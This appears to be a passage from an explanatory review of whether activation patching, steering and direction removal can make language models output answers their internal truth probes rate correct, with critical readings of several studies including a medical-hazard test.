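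The best evidence that a usable answer was present comes from questions that a model answered correctly in one format and wrongly in another. When the hidden state three quarters of the way through the model was patched from the successful prompt into the failed one, the correct token became the most probable in 56% to 89% of cases, compared with at most 12% when the hidden state came from a different question. Patching only the outputs of the late MLPs also worked in at least half of the cases for every model. Patching the late attention heads gave less consistent results, although those heads had dominated the experiments on copying. The evidence covers only 18 to 45 pairs of prompts per model, all about facts that the model could already produce in one of the two formats.

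## Can steering a model's activations make it give the answer it rates correct?

Activation steering is more selective than patching a whole hidden state, which carries over much that is unrelated to whether an answer is right. Researchers choose one direction in the hidden states, such as the one a probe detects, and shift the hidden states along it while the model writes. If the model uses that signal to choose its answer, the shift should change the answer. Probing alone can't test for this causal effect, because a probe can detect information that the model doesn't use.

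Researchers can add to a signal or remove it. If **h** is a hidden state and **v** is a direction of length 1, the new hidden state is

- **h** + α**v** for steering, where α sets the strength;
- **h** − (**h**·**v**)**v** for removal.

If **h** = (3, 4) and **v** = (1, 0), steering at α = 2 gives (5, 4), and removing the component along **v** gives (0, 4). After removal, a probe that uses only the **v** direction gives every answer the same score.

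Timing complicates the test because steering acts while the model is still writing, whereas the probe in the Volvo example rated answers that were already complete. Steering towards "true" might help a model choose Canberra, but if the model has already written "Sydney", it might only make the model treat Sydney as correct.

### Inference-Time Intervention

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, steered LLaMA-7B on TruthfulQA, the set of questions about common misconceptions. Their method has four steps:

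1. Pair the questions with true and false answers, which gives 5,918 labelled pairs, and record the output of every attention head at the last token of each pair.
2. Train a linear probe on each head and test it on pairs held back from training. Many heads did no better than guessing, but the best reached 83.3%. Keep the 48 most accurate heads.
3. For each of these heads, subtract the average output for false answers from the average for true ones. This gives a direction θ. Measure σ, the standard deviation of the head's outputs along θ.
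4. Add ασθ to the head's output at every token the model writes.

Including σ scales the shift to each head's normal variation, so an α of 15 means a shift of 15 standard deviations. The researchers chose the number of heads and the strength by trying different values on a tenth of the questions.

They also steered Alpaca and Vicuna, two versions of LLaMA that other developers had trained to follow instructions. The main score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones. The last column is the share of questions for which the most probable listed option was truthful.

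| Model | Truthful × informative (%) | Truthful (%) | Multiple choice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 30.5 → 42.3 | 31.6 → 45.1 | 25.7 → 28.8 |
| Alpaca | 32.5 → 65.1 | 32.7 → 66.6 | 27.8 → 31.9 |
| Vicuna | 51.5 → 74.0 | 55.6 → 88.6 | 33.3 → 38.9 |

Steering made the answers less helpful. Dividing the first score by the second shows that the share of Vicuna's answers that were informative fell from about 93% to 84%. At higher steering strengths, LLaMA replied "I have no comment" more often, and the combined score eventually fell.

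### Did steering bring out knowledge or change the manner of answering?

Scores for written answers rose by 12 to 33 points, but multiple-choice scores rose by only 3 to 6. If steering mainly made the right answers more probable than the wrong ones, we would expect the two to improve by more similar amounts. Part of the difference could be that steering made the model sound more sceptical, because TruthfulQA's questions invite popular false beliefs and a model can often score points by denying them.

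When each method could use only 5% of the questions, putting worked examples in the prompt raised LLaMA's combined score to 49.5%, compared with 43.5% for steering. The examples could hardly supply facts about the other questions, so they must have changed how the model answered.

Li and colleagues found smaller gains on questions that don't target misconceptions. When steered with the attention heads and directions from TruthfulQA, LLaMA ranked the right answer above a plausible false one on 51.3% of Natural Questions, up from 46.6%, and on 91.1% of TriviaQA questions, up from 89.6%. These gains are harder to attribute to scepticism about popular beliefs. But Li and colleagues didn't report a random-direction control for them, which would show how much steering of similar strength in any direction changes the answers.

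Steering can also reduce errors by making a model more likely to say that it doesn't know. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this on 4,000 factual questions from the PopQA dataset. Three models each gave one greedy answer and five sampled answers per question. The researchers then steered the models away from the average hidden state for questions with at least one right answer among the six, and towards the average for questions with none.

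They call an error uncertain if no answer was right and at most two samples repeated the greedy answer, and confident if at least four samples repeated it. Bracketed figures in the table are for a random direction with the same side effect on unrelated text.

| Change after steering (percentage points) | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain errors that became "I don't know" | 44 (7) | 30 (9) | 18 (1) |
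| Confident errors that became "I don't know" | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Right answers that became "I don't know" | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Errors with a right answer among the samples that became correct | 11 (6) | 3 (6) | 3 (9) |

The models withdrew many wrong answers they were uncertain about but few they were confident in. On questions they could have answered correctly, steering produced the right answer about as often as steering in a random direction did. On a test that counts "I don't know" as truthful, the steered models would score much higher, even though they gave hardly any new correct answers. The last row is weak evidence about truth directions because it covers only 33 to 71 questions per model, and the models were steered towards declining to answer rather than towards the truth.

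### The best direction for a probe may be the wrong one for steering

A probe's weights define a direction along which a model's activations can be steered. When Li and colleagues steered LLaMA-7B along this direction, its combined score for truthfulness and informativeness rose by 4.3 points. Steering along a random direction raised the score by 0.7 points, and steering along the difference between the average activations for true and false answers raised it by 11.8.

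To see why the two directions can differ, suppose a hidden state has only two numbers. The first is the text's formality plus 1 if the answer is true, or minus 1 if it is false. The second is the formality alone. A true answer with formality 3 gives (4, 3), and a false one with formality 5 gives (4, 5). The first number is the same for both, but subtracting the second from the first gives +1 for the true answer and −1 for the false one. The best probe therefore uses the direction (1, −1).

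If true and false answers are equally formal on average, their average activations differ only in the first number, so the difference points along (1, 0). Steering along the probe's direction would also lower the second number, which might make the text less formal without making it any truer.

Sadeghi and Becker measured how much this matters with a family of directions that runs from one kind to the other:

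**w** ∝ (Σ + λ**I**)⁻¹ **d**

Here **d** is the difference between the averages, Σ describes how hidden states vary among answers with the same label, and **I** is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction that corrects for this variation, as a good probe does. As λ grows, **w** approaches **d**. To compare directions fairly, the researchers scaled each one to change the models' predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount.

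On TruthfulQA, the best probe directions had AUROCs of at least 0.96, but steering along them changed the models' preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as steering along **d**. For positive and negative reviews, the best probe directions steered about as well as **d**, so the gap between probing and steering performance depends on the property. A failed attempt to steer along a probe's direction is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the information the probe detects.

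### Factual questions and random controls

On TruthfulQA, the effect of steering seems to depend on the specific direction used. Cho and colleagues found a direction in Qwen2-7B's activations using 200 of the questions and tested it on the other 617. The score was 9.1 points higher with the strongest push towards correct answers than with the strongest push away from them. A random direction changed the score by −0.8 points, and a direction at right angles to the learned one changed it by −0.3. But the 9.1 points include both the gain from pushing towards correct answers and the loss from pushing away from them, so the improvement over the unsteered model may be considerably smaller.

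The effect is much weaker on ordinary facts. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 1,000 questions from SimpleQA Verified. They paired each right answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured the change in

log P(right answer) − log P(wrong answer)

Steering along directions specific to one kind of truth, such as facts or definitions, raised this difference by 0.05 on average, which multiplies the odds of the right answer by about 1.05. Steering along a general direction lowered the difference by 0.07, even though that direction identified true statements of many kinds. Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may be a mixture of specific ones, and that only the specific ones affect the output.

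Steering had almost no effect on questions where the model initially preferred the wrong answer, which are the ones that matter for the generator–validator gap. It helped most where the model was already confident and right, and there it worked by lowering the probability of the wrong answer rather than raising that of the right one.

### A medical test

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether steering could correct dangerous mistakes. Models read 400 short patient descriptions and had to say whether each required action. Physicians had labelled 144 as hazards and 256 as benign. Qwen 2.5 7B detected 65 of the hazards, or 45%, while a probe on its hidden states separated hazards from benign cases with an AUROC of 0.982. The paper describes the difference between these two figures as a 53-point gap between the model's knowledge and its actions.

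This subtraction compares two different measures. AUROC depends only on the ranking of cases, while the detection rate also depends on how readily a model flags them. If a model ranked every hazard above every benign case but flagged only the top 65, it would have an AUROC of 1 and a detection rate of 45%.

The origin of the cases also made the probe's task easier. A physician wrote half of the descriptions, and these include 132 of the 144 hazards. The other half are real patient messages, and these include 188 of the 256 benign cases. Suppose a classifier recognised only the source and gave every written case a higher score than every real message. In a random pair of one hazard and one benign case, it would rank the hazard higher with probability

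(132/144) × (188/256) = 0.67

The two cases would come from the same source, and so tie, with probability 0.30. If ties count as half, an AUROC of 0.83 is possible without any medical knowledge. The probe did better, but it already reached 0.964 at the earliest layer, before the model had done much processing. Much of its success may therefore come from the words in the descriptions rather than from any judgement the model had formed.

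The 45% is probably too low as well. A program counted a hazard as detected only if the reply contained certain phrases, such as "call your doctor", so it missed equivalent advice in the third person, such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A better version of the program gave a detection rate of 73%, so the model had apparently recognised about half of the 79 "missed" hazards.

Basu and colleagues tried four interventions. One used Steerling-8B, a model that passes its computation through 33,732 labelled medical concepts, whose levels researchers can set by hand. The other three used Qwen. One of these set 20 hazard-related features from a sparse autoencoder to their average level in detected hazards. The other two added the difference between the average hidden states for detected and missed hazards, one at layer 22 and one at layer 23, so they are nearly the same method.

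| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Detections lost | Same test with a random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | 26 corrected, 29 lost |
| Autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 corrected, 0 lost |
| Push at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | none reported |
| Push at layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 7 corrected, 7 lost |
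| Push at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | not run |

The best result corrected 24% of the missed hazards and lost 6% of the correct detections. The researchers ran out of computing time before they could test a random direction at that strength. At strength 5, a random direction corrected 3 missed hazards and lost 9 correct detections, a net loss of 6, while the chosen direction had a net gain of 10. The chosen direction therefore probably had a specific effect.

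It is less clear whether steering made the model better at recognizing hazards. The researchers built the direction from the same 144 hazards they then tried to correct, which could inflate the result. The table also leaves out false alarms among the benign cases, so a general push towards urgent advice would look like an improvement. Many of the misses were due to phrasing, so the direction may have partly pushed the model towards phrases the program could detect.

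The interventions Basu and colleagues tested corrected at most a quarter of the apparent misses. They conclude that interpretability methods can't reliably turn a model's internal knowledge into correct output, which is a broader claim than their results support.

### Why an intervention can fail

One possible reason is that the model doesn't use the signal. This is plausible for a probe that works at the earliest layer, because it may only be detecting words in the prompt.

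Another possible explanation is that Basu and colleagues steered in the wrong direction, rather than along the one that separated hazards from benign cases. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.50 at layer 23, or an angle of 60 degrees. Their experiment therefore doesn't directly test whether Qwen uses the information their probe found.

The intervention may also be too weak or too crude. In the autoencoder test, for example, neither the hazard features nor the random ones changed any verdict. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a probe could read the truth perfectly, but pushes of up to 8.6% of the hidden state's typical length had no consistent effect on whether the model answered truthfully. Larger pushes might work. The researchers also tried choosing the sign of the push for each case, since pushing every case the same way could help some answers and harm others, with no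 effect on average.

A single direction may carry too little of the relevant information. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) studied yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. Pushing the model's activations along one direction did not flip its answer, but replacing the whole hidden state with one from a matching common-sense question did. The replacement may have worked because it carried the full intended signal, but it may also have carried something else, such as the tendency to say "Yes".

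### Removing the truth signal

Removal avoids having to choose a strength. If a model's answer depends on a truth signal, deleting the signal should change the answer.

In *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, Ghosh (2026) tested this by telling Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. The models then labeled 41% to 89% of that period's false beliefs as true, compared with 3% to 6% without the persona. The truth probes' readings for these statements also shifted towards "true", but removing the truth directions reduced the persona's effect by only 0% to 13%.

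A probe at the position where the model gives its answer might be closer to the actual decision. Its readings correlated strongly with the models' answers (0.82 to 0.94), but it accounted for only 1% to 18% of the persona's effect on those answers, so most of the effect reached them by another route.

Ghosh is fairly confident about the effect, less certain about the mechanism, and notes that the results cover only linear probes. Removing one direction may also leave copies of the signal elsewhere. When Ying and colleagues repeatedly removed a general truth direction and trained a new probe on what remained, the first five directions they found were all accurate across many kinds of statement. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) found that, in small models, a single direction captured less of the readable information when the models could produce fewer of the facts. Removing one direction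 may therefore be least informative for the facts a model fails to recall.

A persona may also change the direction that represents truth. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* found that models represent traits such as assertiveness differently under different personas. If the same applies to truth, directions found with the ordinary assistant persona may miss part of the signal when the model plays a scholar from 1500.

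A null result from removing a direction is easier to interpret if the same procedure has been shown to change answers in another case. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tested this by removing the direction associated with the correct answer's own token on 116 prompts that a model had answered correctly. The model stopped giving the correct answer in 99 cases, compared with 3 when a random direction was removed. This is expected, since the token's direction helps set its score.

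Ghosh's experiment also differs from an ordinary factual mistake because the persona instruction encouraged the models to affirm falsehoods. When a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia without such an instruction, its answer may or may not depend more on the signal that a probe reads.
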